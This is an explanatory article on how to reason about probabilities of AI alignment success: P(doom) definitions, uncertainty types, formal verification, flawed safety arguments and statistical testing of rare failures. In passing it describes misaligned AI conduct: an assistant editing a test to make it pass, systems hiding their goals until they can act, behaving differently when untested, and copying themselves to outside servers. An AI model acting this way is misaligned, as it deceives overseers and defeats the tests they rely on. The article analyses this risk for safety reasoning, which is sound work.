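# Probabilities of AI alignment success and deployment decisions under uncertainty

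## What a probability of alignment success is a probability of

AI alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train a modern system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it behaves well on the training examples, rather than writing those goals into it directly. The system can behave well on those examples for reasons nobody wanted. For example, a coding assistant asked to make a failing test pass might edit the test. That kind of mismatch is a nuisance in a coding assistant, but many researchers think that in a system that can plan for months and hide what it is doing, it could kill very large numbers of people or permanently take control of events away from humans.

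Alignment success, in this setting, means that a deployed system does not cause a catastrophe through goals or behaviour its makers did not intend. Authors set the threshold for "catastrophe" differently, at a million deaths, the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or human extinction. Nobody can yet prove that a given advanced system is free of unintended goals, so anyone who decides to release one acts on a degree of confidence drawn from tests, written safety arguments, step-by-step estimates or expert opinion.

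Success in this sense requires less than alignment. A system with bad goals still counts as a success if it is too weak to do much harm or if safeguards stop it. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a model's goals are sound, and 95% confident that the safeguards would hold if the goals were bad. The probability of success is then 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.995, so the developer could describe the same model as 90% likely to be aligned or 99.5% likely to be safe to deploy.

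### Credence, calibration and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The textbook way to define someone's credence is through a bet. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow regards 70p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, explains that this method fails for human extinction, because a ticket that pays only when everybody is dead is worth nothing, however likely its holder thinks extinction is.

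The essay replaces the bet with a wheel. A genie offers to settle the fate of the world with one spin of a wheel whose "lose" sector has a known size. Anyone who thinks the world's present course is riskier than the wheel should spin. The sector size at which a person switches from spinning to refusing is that person's credence in doom, so someone who would spin at 9% and refuse at 11% has a credence of about 10%. This defines what the credence means but doesn't show whether it is well founded.

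The usual check on that is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which she gives a probability of 80% turn out true, and likewise for other probabilities. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, made experts' vague predictions checkable by tying each one to an objective measure and a deadline. This is little use for a prediction that all humans will die, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true. It also distorts scoring. A common rule penalises a forecaster by the square of her error, so a credence of 0.1 in an event that does not happen gets a penalty of 0.01. Anyone alive to score a forecast of doom is in a world where doom did not happen, so the best-scoring forecast is always zero. Harford reports that Tetlock is now part of a project that asks about AI disasters of increasing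 severity, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Disasters of that size could happen and leave people to score the forecasts. A good record on them would be some evidence of judgement about larger ones, though the skill may not extend to the largest.

Credences can guide decisions through expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A ticket with a 30% chance of paying £100 has an expected value of £30, although it never pays £30. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 of a percentage point, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, which is 0.001 times a world population of a little over eight billion. The effort would actually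 either save everyone or make no difference. Expected-value reasoning treats this small chance of saving everyone as equal to saving eight million people for certain, and some people who accept such reasoning for lottery tickets are reluctant to apply it here.

Conditional and unconditional probabilities are also easily confused. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing supposing that another happens; an unconditional one supposes nothing. Someone might put the chance that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) arrives by 2040 at 50%, and the chance of catastrophe by then, if it does arrive, at 20%. Her unconditional probability of catastrophe from superintelligence by 2040 is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Both 10% and 20% accurately describe her view, but a headline will include only one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's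 board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if it builds it "without more robust alignment", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His statement has two conditions, that humanity builds superintelligence and that it does so without more robust alignment, and doesn't include a probability for either.

### Three different successes

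"The chance that alignment succeeds" may refer to a single product, to a way of making products, or to what happens to humanity. A hypothetical example can distinguish these meanings. A developer is about to release a model for a year. Catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and the example assumes that superintelligence will eventually arrive. An employee imagines 1,000 equally likely futures and sorts them.

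| The model and the method | Futures | Of these, humanity gets through the arrival of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The model causes a catastrophe during its year | 10 | 0 |
| The model does no such harm, but the training method would fail on superintelligence | 390 | 78 |
| The model does no such harm, and the method would also work on superintelligence | 600 | 420 |
| All futures | 1,000 | 498 |

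She is 99% confident that this model will cause no catastrophe in this deployment, 60% confident that the developer's method would work on much stronger systems, and about 50% confident that humanity gets through. These credences are consistent because they concern different outcomes. Even if the method works, a rival with a worse method may get there first, or somebody may use a perfectly obedient system to start a war. Humanity could also get through although the method would have failed, because people notice in time or another developer has a better one. She now expects such rescues in 78 of 390 futures, or 20%. If she raised that share to 60%, humanity's chance would rise to about 65%, above the method's 60%.

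One of the main disputes in the field is how far confidence should fall between this year's model and a much stronger one. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a very steep fall. They grant that researchers can learn a lot about weak AIs, but argue that the first AI strong enough to be a point of no return will differ from them in many critical ways, and that a method has to handle all of those differences before anyone has observed them. They are responding to people who expect AI to improve in small steps, with trial and error at each step keeping the systems in check. Someone who holds that view might write 900 where the table has 600. The two sides disagree about whether good behaviour in one generation is strong evidence about the next, and testing the present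 generation alone cannot settle that.

A takeover can also come after an alignment success. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks down Christiano's estimates and lists a 7% chance that the AI people build does not take over but builds a smarter AI, and that a takeover eventually follows. A developer that considered only its own model would count that future as a success, at least at first.

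### Chance that varies and facts that are fixed

A language model may answer the same question differently each time because the software picks its words partly at random. Some failures are random in this way, so the same request might go well 999 times and badly once. But once training ends, a system either has dangerous goals or does not, and every copy is the same in this respect unless further training changes it. A developer's 1% credence that the system has such goals therefore describes the developer's uncertainty about that fact.

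Specialists call the randomness aleatoric uncertainty and the ignorance epistemic uncertainty. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology illustrates both with a die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The uncertainty about which face will land up is aleatoric. The uncertainty about what is on the other three faces is epistemic, because their markings are already fixed and more rolls will not change them.

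When a system is run many times, a risk that is independent in each run leads to very different outcomes from a risk that all the runs share. If an insurer covers 10,000 cars, each with an independent 1% chance of a crash this year, it can expect about 100 crashes, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. Suppose instead that someone runs 10,000 copies of one AI model, with a 1% credence that the model has goals that would make every copy do harm. The expected number of harmful copies is also 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000. Insuring many cars makes the insurer's losses more predictable because independent crashes average out, but running many copies doesn't have this effect when they all share the same flaw.

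The difference does not always make things look worse. If each of 100 uses carried a fresh 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99^100, about 63%. If the 1% is a credence about a fixed fact, it is still 1% after 100 uses. Most real cases mix the two. Let *c* be the credence that a flaw exists and *q* the chance that an existing flaw shows itself in any one use. The risk over *n* uses is then

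*c* × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*).

With *c* at 10% and *q* at one in a thousand, the risk is 0.01% for a single use, 6.3% for a thousand uses and almost exactly 10% for ten thousand, after which more uses barely raise it. Mistakenly treating the 0.01% as an independent chance on each use would give 63% for ten thousand uses. A developer who quotes a risk "per use" therefore has to say whether that risk is independent across uses.

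Experience with a system can reduce ignorance about whether it is dangerous, within limits. If a dangerous system had a 50% chance of showing signs of danger in its first month, a month without such signs would lower a 1% credence in danger to about 0.5%. But months without signs of danger are almost no evidence of safety if a dangerous system would hide its intentions and wait to act.

Some researchers distrust the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* compares the categories to clouds whose edges blur up close, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the usual discussions are incoherent and that two labels are too few for all the quantities researchers want to describe. A coin toss, for example, is random to a spectator but fairly predictable with a good enough camera and computer.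 For deployment decisions, the labels matter less than whether failures in separate uses are independent or have a common cause.

Lohn argues, more radically, that ignorance dominates in AI risk and that a single probability is a poor way to express it. Suppose we have seen three faces of a six-sided die, and one has a star. A reasonable estimate of the chance that the next roll shows a star is 1/3, but only one of the six faces is known to have a star, and as many as four could. Lohn wants experts to report how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence against it is, and how much they don't know. This is good advice on reporting, since a 25% based on a lot of evidence and a 25% based on almost none call for different research. But a decision-maker still has to release a model or hold it back, and either way acts as if the risk were above or below some threshold.

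### How "P(doom)" came into use

Much of the public argument about these credences uses the shorthand "P(doom)", for the probability of doom. The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have used it first, in an online comment of May 2009, when he asked why people kept overestimating that probability. He was referring to predictions of the end of the world in general. The shorthand circulated among people who worried about AI and became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. It reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him and said he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

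The meaning of Hubinger's figure began to change almost at once. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which objects to the figure as "a hunch with a percent sign", quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates his words as a chance of destruction "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. Axios set his figure beside a 25% estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but Amodei was estimating the chance of things going "really, really badly". Another explainer from the same week, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

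Dates and conditions also vary. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several meanings of the term: death caused by AI within five to ten years, death caused by AI within 80 to 200 years, and death shortly after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area) or of superintelligence, assuming it arrives. He wants people to drop the term. A comment on the piece at the Effective Altruism Forum proposes a milder change, giving separate numbers for the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI.

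A reader of King's essay uses an imaginary conversation to show how this confusion can hide a disagreement. Alice gives a P(doom) of 90%, meaning that humans will probably lose control of their future. Bob gives 5%, meaning that AI will probably not kill everyone, and adds that building it is worth the risk. Bob also thinks a loss of control is 95% likely, but he accepts that as a consequence of building AI. The two hold nearly the same beliefs about what will happen, but they disagree about whether disempowerment is acceptable and never discuss it. Common usage doesn't settle which of them is using "doom" correctly. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a forum poll, about 80% of respondents did not count disempowerment as doom, but the question received only 21 answers.

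*Taboo P(doom)* traces the confusion to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's notion of existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and the permanent loss of most of what humanity might have become. By that standard, a comfortable future under machine rule can be a catastrophe. *Taboo P(doom)* also points out that "the probability that we're doomed" can mean the probability that the bad outcome is already unavoidable. Someone who thinks the outcome depends on what governments do next could think it likely to happen but unlikely to be unavoidable already.

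The numbers still have some value, and the event can be defined briefly. Gowers says in one sentence at the start that he means only extinction by AI. But defining the event precisely does not provide evidence of how likely it is. An engineer can use measured loads and the records of other bridges to calculate the chance that a bridge will collapse. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that a personal P(doom) is structurally different from such a figure, though it accepts that people should generally quantify their uncertainty.

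Subtracting a P(doom) from 100% does not give the probability of alignment success. Suppose the chance of extinction within ten years is 10%, superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving in that time, and all of the danger comes from it. Then, if superintelligence arrives, the chance of extinction in that period is 20% and the chance of survival is 80%, not 90%. Neither figure is much evidence about a model on sale this year, whose probability of alignment success could still be 99%. The 80% also includes futures in which machines run the world and people live on under them, because the original 10% covers only extinction.

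## Why certainty cannot be the target

Requiring developers to prove that an AI system is safe before they release it would not remove all doubt, though a cautious person might prefer this to arguing over easily misread figures such as 80% or 99%. The proof would concern a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong, and even careful people make mistakes in their arguments. A rule that tolerated no doubt would therefore forbid every AI system powerful enough to matter, and it would ignore any harm that came from doing without them. Each step of this argument is disputed, and the most developed reply comes from those who put their hopes in proof.

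### What a proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written requirement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known plan for applying it to advanced AI. In this plan, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the AI against the specification and produces a proof that others can inspect. In a power grid, the world model might describe the lines, generators and demand, and the specification might set limits on voltage. The verifier would approve only commands that keep the voltage within those limits in every situation the model allows.

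Formal verification gives stronger assurance than testing because it covers every case in the model, not just the ones somebody tried. It also works without anyone understanding the AI, since the verifier can reject a command even if a system with bad goals wrote it. A proven upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification also counts as a guarantee, so the guarantee does not have to be absolute.

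The world model could be wrong, and supporters of the plan have considered this. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the plan, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model only has to show that a temperature will stay below 50, it can be right without predicting the temperature. Similarly, a model can include a range of things a person might do, all of which the verifier must then check. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares the model with incoming observations and hands control to a simpler backup system when they diverge. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough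 to model well. This last argument is weaker, because the AI might have a good model when its overseers do not.

Doubt about the model of the world carries over into the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000 steps. The true probability may be higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

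Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this approach has only moved the problem of showing that a system is safe, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. His example is a proposal that, as he describes it, would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replies in a comment on Ammann's essay that the machine would only have to prove that a sequence is on an approved list, drawn up by, say, a biosafety board. That is far more practical, but the proof then guarantees only that the sequence is on the list, and whether the listed sequences are harmless depends on the board's judgement.

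How much the gap between model and reality matters depends on the subject. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) explains that the gap can effectively vanish in pure mathematics, because nothing relevant lies outside the formal system. The remaining danger is that someone translates the informal question into the wrong formal statement. A model of a power grid does differ from the real grid, but engineers understand grids well. Ammann thinks the approach suits grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. To specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, for instance, someone would need a definition of harm and a model of what happens when people act on the advice.

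Theorems also limit what verification can achieve. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states one such limit in its title. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows another, which is that some individual cases contain more information than a fixed formal system can handle, even with faster computers. These results rule out a universal checker, but they don't show that any particular system is impossible to verify. In the discussion of Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro answers a similar objection by pointing out that engineers can design a system to be verifiable. The case against certainty therefore rests mainly on the differences between the formal model and the real world.

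### Bounding the probability of harm

In his recent work, Yoshua Bengio accepts that nobody knows which model of the world is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of competing theories, one of which is correct. If the theories' estimates of harm were averaged, the others could outweigh the correct one. Adopting the highest estimate would give a safe upper limit, but a single implausible theory could then block every action. The method therefore multiplies each theory's estimate of harm by the theory's plausibility given the data, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's estimate as the limit.

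Suppose three theories have plausibilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and put the chance that some action does harm at 0.1%, 2% and 30% respectively. The average chance of harm, weighted by plausibility, is about 0.6%. The method multiplies each theory's plausibility by its chance of harm, which gives 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.003. It then picks the theory with the largest product, here the third, and sets the limit at that theory's 30%, which is high enough whichever theory is true. If new data cut the third theory's plausibility to 0.1%, the second theory would have the largest product and the limit would fall to 2%, which would be far too low if the third theory were true. With enough independent observations from a fixed source, the limit provably holds eventually, as long as the true theory had some plausibility at the start. With finite data, the limits hold only with some probability, and a tighter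 limit is generally less likely to hold.

A newer result concerns the training of the AI itself. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training never rewards it for what happens as a result of its answers, so it has no direct incentive to steer events. They prove that

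probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, among all the predictors that random starting settings could produce. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

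These figures are only illustrative. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because a serious catastrophe would take many coordinated false answers, and that *C* is likely to be small because training contains no signal that favours such answers. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a measurement of a working system. The result also leaves out honest mistakes from lack of data, misuse by people, and agents developers build on top of the predictor. It defines safety relative to the best judgement the data allow, so it gives no protection against hazards the data do not reveal.

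The largest public programme built on guaranteed safe AI has changed its focus. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave it £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original hope was to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". Ammann writes in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and the programme now concentrates on tools for verifying software and critical infrastructure. She also notes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people still have to examine.

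David Dalrymple, who led the programme until recently, is one of the leading advocates of guarantees, but no proof supports his own estimate of the risk. He now puts his probability of doom below 5%, down from above 70% in 2022, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast introduction written by an AI model. His new figure rests largely on his conversations with recent models, and he warns listeners not to change their minds because of it, since he can't share that evidence with them.

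### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose a safety report gives a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the risk if the report's argument is sound, whereas a decision-maker needs the risk overall. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. If X happens, it happens either with A true or with A false, and the two cases cannot overlap, so

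P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying that to each term gives

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A.

Now suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the risk is 10%. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.00100099,

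or about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report's authors refined their calculation until it gave one in a billion, the total would hardly change. To bring the total down to about one in a million, they would have to cut the chance of a flaw from one in a hundred to about one in 100,000, or show that the risk is small even if the argument fails. The 10% is an assumption, of course. At 1% the total would be about one in 10,000, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

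A 1% chance of a flaw does not seem too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them faced the scrutiny that papers in top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues sort mistakes into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were experts in a hard science who knew the stakes, but they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

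The closest comparison to a safety report on AI comes from particle physics. Before an American collider called RHIC opened, physicists calculated that its chance of producing a form of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps, and if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. The safety case did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers will always find themselves on a planet that has survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held despite the flaw.

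*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case, in which a physicist discussing the risk of a black-hole disaster at a later collider, the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that his reasoning was mistaken would be 10³¹ times larger. The theory may correctly give a figure that small, but no one could justify an overall credence that low.

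The formula raises very low estimates of risk and lowers very high ones, because estimates near 0% or 100% have little room to become more extreme. If an argument that AI will cause extinction with 99.9% probability has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 20% in that case, the overall probability is about 92%. The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues suppose a 90% chance that they are wrong and a report's figure of one in a billion is right, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The combined estimate is then about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's.

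A second argument can reduce the doubt if it would fail for different reasons. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. With the 10% risk from the earlier example, the total risk falls to about one in 90,000. But if half of each argument's 1% came from an assumption they share, both would be flawed about 0.5% of the time, and the total risk would be about one in 2,000. Two safety arguments for an AI system could easily share an assumption, such as that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The later discussion of safety cases covers how developers combine such arguments in practice.

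Ord and colleagues ask whether the remaining doubt is small enough for the stakes, rather than requiring that it be eliminated. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider, then with a world population of 6.5 billion, the second term of the formula (the chance that the safety argument is flawed and disaster follows) must be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a flawed argument were only one in 10,000, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and they called for more analysis before the collider ran.

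### Zero as the only acceptable risk

If some doubt always remains, a rule that demands certainty can approve only systems too weak to do harm. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *AGI Ruin* (2022) by suggesting a sponge to anyone who only wants an object that does nothing dangerous. But a sponge can't stop a careless developer from building a dangerous AI six months later. Refusing to build also means giving up benefits, such as cures that a useful system might have helped to find. A decision not to build therefore still depends on probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and contested estimates are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is just one of the options.

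Some people argue that if nobody can be certain AI will be safe, nobody should build it, because extinction is permanent and would kill billions of people who never agreed to the risk. In their view, the only acceptable probability of extinction is zero, so developers should stop their research and shut down existing systems. They argue that nobody would accept a 1% chance of an airliner crashing, even though far fewer people would die.

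Taken literally, this rule forbids every option, including a shutdown, because humanity would still face asteroids and pandemics, and somebody might break the ban. Forbidding only *added* risk from AI would at least permit stopping, but it can lead to the more dangerous future. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of extinction this century without a certain AI system is 0.5%, mostly from engineered diseases. The system would cut that to 0.2% through better vaccines and surveillance but add 0.1% of its own, for a total of 0.3%. The revised rule would forbid the system and leave the risk at 0.5%. If the system added 0.4% instead, forbidding it would be right, but the rule would give that answer only by luck, because it doesn't compare the total risk with and without the system.

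Airliners occasionally crash, and regulators let them fly because there is good evidence that the risk is very low. The comparison therefore supports a strict limit on risk rather than zero risk, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to impose the risk. Someone who holds this view can consistently call for a halt today, on the grounds that no developer of a very powerful system can show that the risk is below the limit. This is the most defensible form of the zero-risk position, but it has to specify the limit as a number and account for what would be lost by waiting, which later sections discuss.

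Taking small risks seriously would not forbid everything, though critics of caution claim it would. Nobody can strictly prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world, but Ord and colleagues answer that, with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. AI is different because there are proposed mechanisms by which it could cause a catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the probabilities people give for such a catastrophe are very far from tiny.

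### The 50% standard

Some of the people most worried about AI ask for much less than certainty. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that carries out a "pivotal" task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He calls a task pivotal if it is large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI systems, though he says he doesn't advocate it. Soares has adopted the same threshold as his definition of a "safe" AGI. He stresses that the system must be able to do something pivotal, since a useless system is easy to make safe. He does not think pushing for proofs is fruitful.

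Yudkowsky's standard seems less monstrous given his expectation that AGI built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If the alternative is a 95% chance of extinction, a system with a 50% chance of causing a billion or more deaths is a large improvement. Someone who puts the danger of the present course at 10% should reject the same system. The threshold of a billion deaths is also odd, because a system certain to kill 900 million people would meet the standard.

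Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares expects anyone to stop at 50%. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who could get that far could probably get the risk below 5% "with only slightly more effort". Soares compares the problem to finding a probabilistic circuit, a computing device that uses randomness and sometimes gives the wrong answer. He argues that if a circuit is right 51% of the time, it is probably not hard to raise its success rate much further.

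A standard way to make a yes-or-no circuit more reliable is to run it many times and take the majority answer. If each run is right 51% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right about 58% of the time with 101 runs, 74% with 1,001, and 98% with 10,001. Accuracy rises because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out.

The errors cancel only if they are independent. If the 49% reflects doubt about whether the system has dangerous goals, which every copy would share, voting leaves the success rate at 51%. In a mixed case, there might be a 30% chance that all copies share a flaw, and without that flaw each copy might err independently 27% of the time. One copy would then succeed about 51% of the time, and voting could raise that to at most 70%. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same condition to backup components in ordinary engineering, where two parts that each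 fail once in *n* uses fail together once in *n*² only if their failures are independent.

Repetition also works only if wrong answers do no harm before the vote, as in a circuit, where wrong outputs are outvoted. If an AI fails at a pivotal task, a billion people may be dead, and there is no second run. Performing two such tasks, each with an independent 49% chance of disaster, would give a 74% chance of at least one disaster. The copies could vote on a plan before any of them acted, but dangerous copies might agree on a dangerous plan, and people might not be able to tell. Yudkowsky himself insists that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", which is hard to reconcile with an argument from repeated trials.

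Soares says only that the problem is "a bit like" finding such a circuit, and he may mean something looser. Perhaps nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from almost no chance of survival to an even one, and anyone who has done that understands the problem well enough to fix most of what is left. That could be right if the remaining 49% consists of many separate defects that engineers can find and repair one at a time. It could also be right if the outcome depends on the random settings at the start of training, provided developers can tell a good result from a bad one before release. It is wrong if the 51% is a credence in a single theory, for example that training that works on weak systems also works on strong ones. More engineering does not make such a theory true, and the most informative test of it may be the deployment itself, which nobody can repeat.

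## What testing can show about rare failures

A developer can learn something about a system before deployment by running it many times and counting the failures. If failures occur at random, the developer can easily calculate how strongly a record with no failures supports a low failure rate.

### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

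*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the limit is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Reaching a limit of 10% takes 29 trials without a failure, 1% takes 299, and one in a million takes about three million. A single failure in 299 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

People call this a 95% upper limit because a system with a higher failure rate would produce a record this clean less than 5% of the time. That is different from a 95% credence that the rate is below the limit, which would also depend on the tester's prior beliefs.

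In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a flight-control program that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, someone testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and someone testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years. They also examined the shortcut of fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after programmers removed the first bug and 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

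Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. In a simple version of their argument, someone starts out thinking every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then sees *n* clean trials. She should assign a probability of (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1) to the next *n* trials also being clean, so a thousand clean days would justify only about even odds on a thousand more. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

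Few assessors start with no idea at all, but few can state a full set of prior beliefs either. Researchers later developed conservative Bayesian methods, which need only a partial belief. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, from the way engineers built a system, that it fails at most once in 10,000 uses. She wants to know whether it fails at most once in 1,000. The method arranges her belief in the least favourable way that fits what she said, with 90% on a rate of exactly one in 10,000 and 10% on a rate just above one in 1,000. A system with the lower rate gets through 3,000 trials without failing 74% of the time, and a system with the higher rate does so 5% of the time. After 3,000 clean trials, her confidence that the system meets the one-in-1,000 limit is at least

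0.9 × 0.74 / (0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.05),

or about 99.3%. The trials help a lot here, but only because she already had good grounds for the 90%.

A large AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel, so it could probably test three million short conversations. Testing three million week-long projects would be much harder. Even if none of the conversations failed, they would only support an upper limit of one failure per million conversations, and a popular assistant has a million conversations in well under a day.

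### When the tests differ from deployment

The rule of three also assumes that inputs in deployment come from the same source as the test inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) comes closer to meeting this assumption by having the new model continue the openings of past conversations with users. The forecasts are good only if future conversations resemble the sampled ones, and new applications, new tools, world events and the season can all change what people ask. Even if the conversations are similar, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

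Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a separate AI model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that were not meant to trick the models being tested. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that the small model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about five times in a trillion. For the most dangerous rewording, which asked about ways to "belittle" someone, the estimate was 1.5 in a thousand. A tester who used only the original wording would have greatly underestimated the risk.

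Someone also has to recognise each failure, and developers increasingly leave that to another AI model. If the grader detects only half of the failures, independently each time, a clean record supports an upper limit of 6/*n* on the failure rate instead of 3/*n*. If the grader never detects a certain type of failure, no number of trials can put an upper limit on the rate of that type. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* adds that AI-generated feedback and learned graders can make the data statistically dependent, so that a system appears to pass a valid statistical check while still breaking its safety constraints.

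Dangerous goals are even harder to test for, because a system has the same goals in every trial but they may affect its behaviour only in some situations. A model might behave well in every ordinary conversation but copy itself to an outside server if it had the access and a good chance of escaping notice. If the tests never create that situation, three million clean trials are hardly better evidence than thirty that the model wouldn't copy itself.

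### What a passed test is worth

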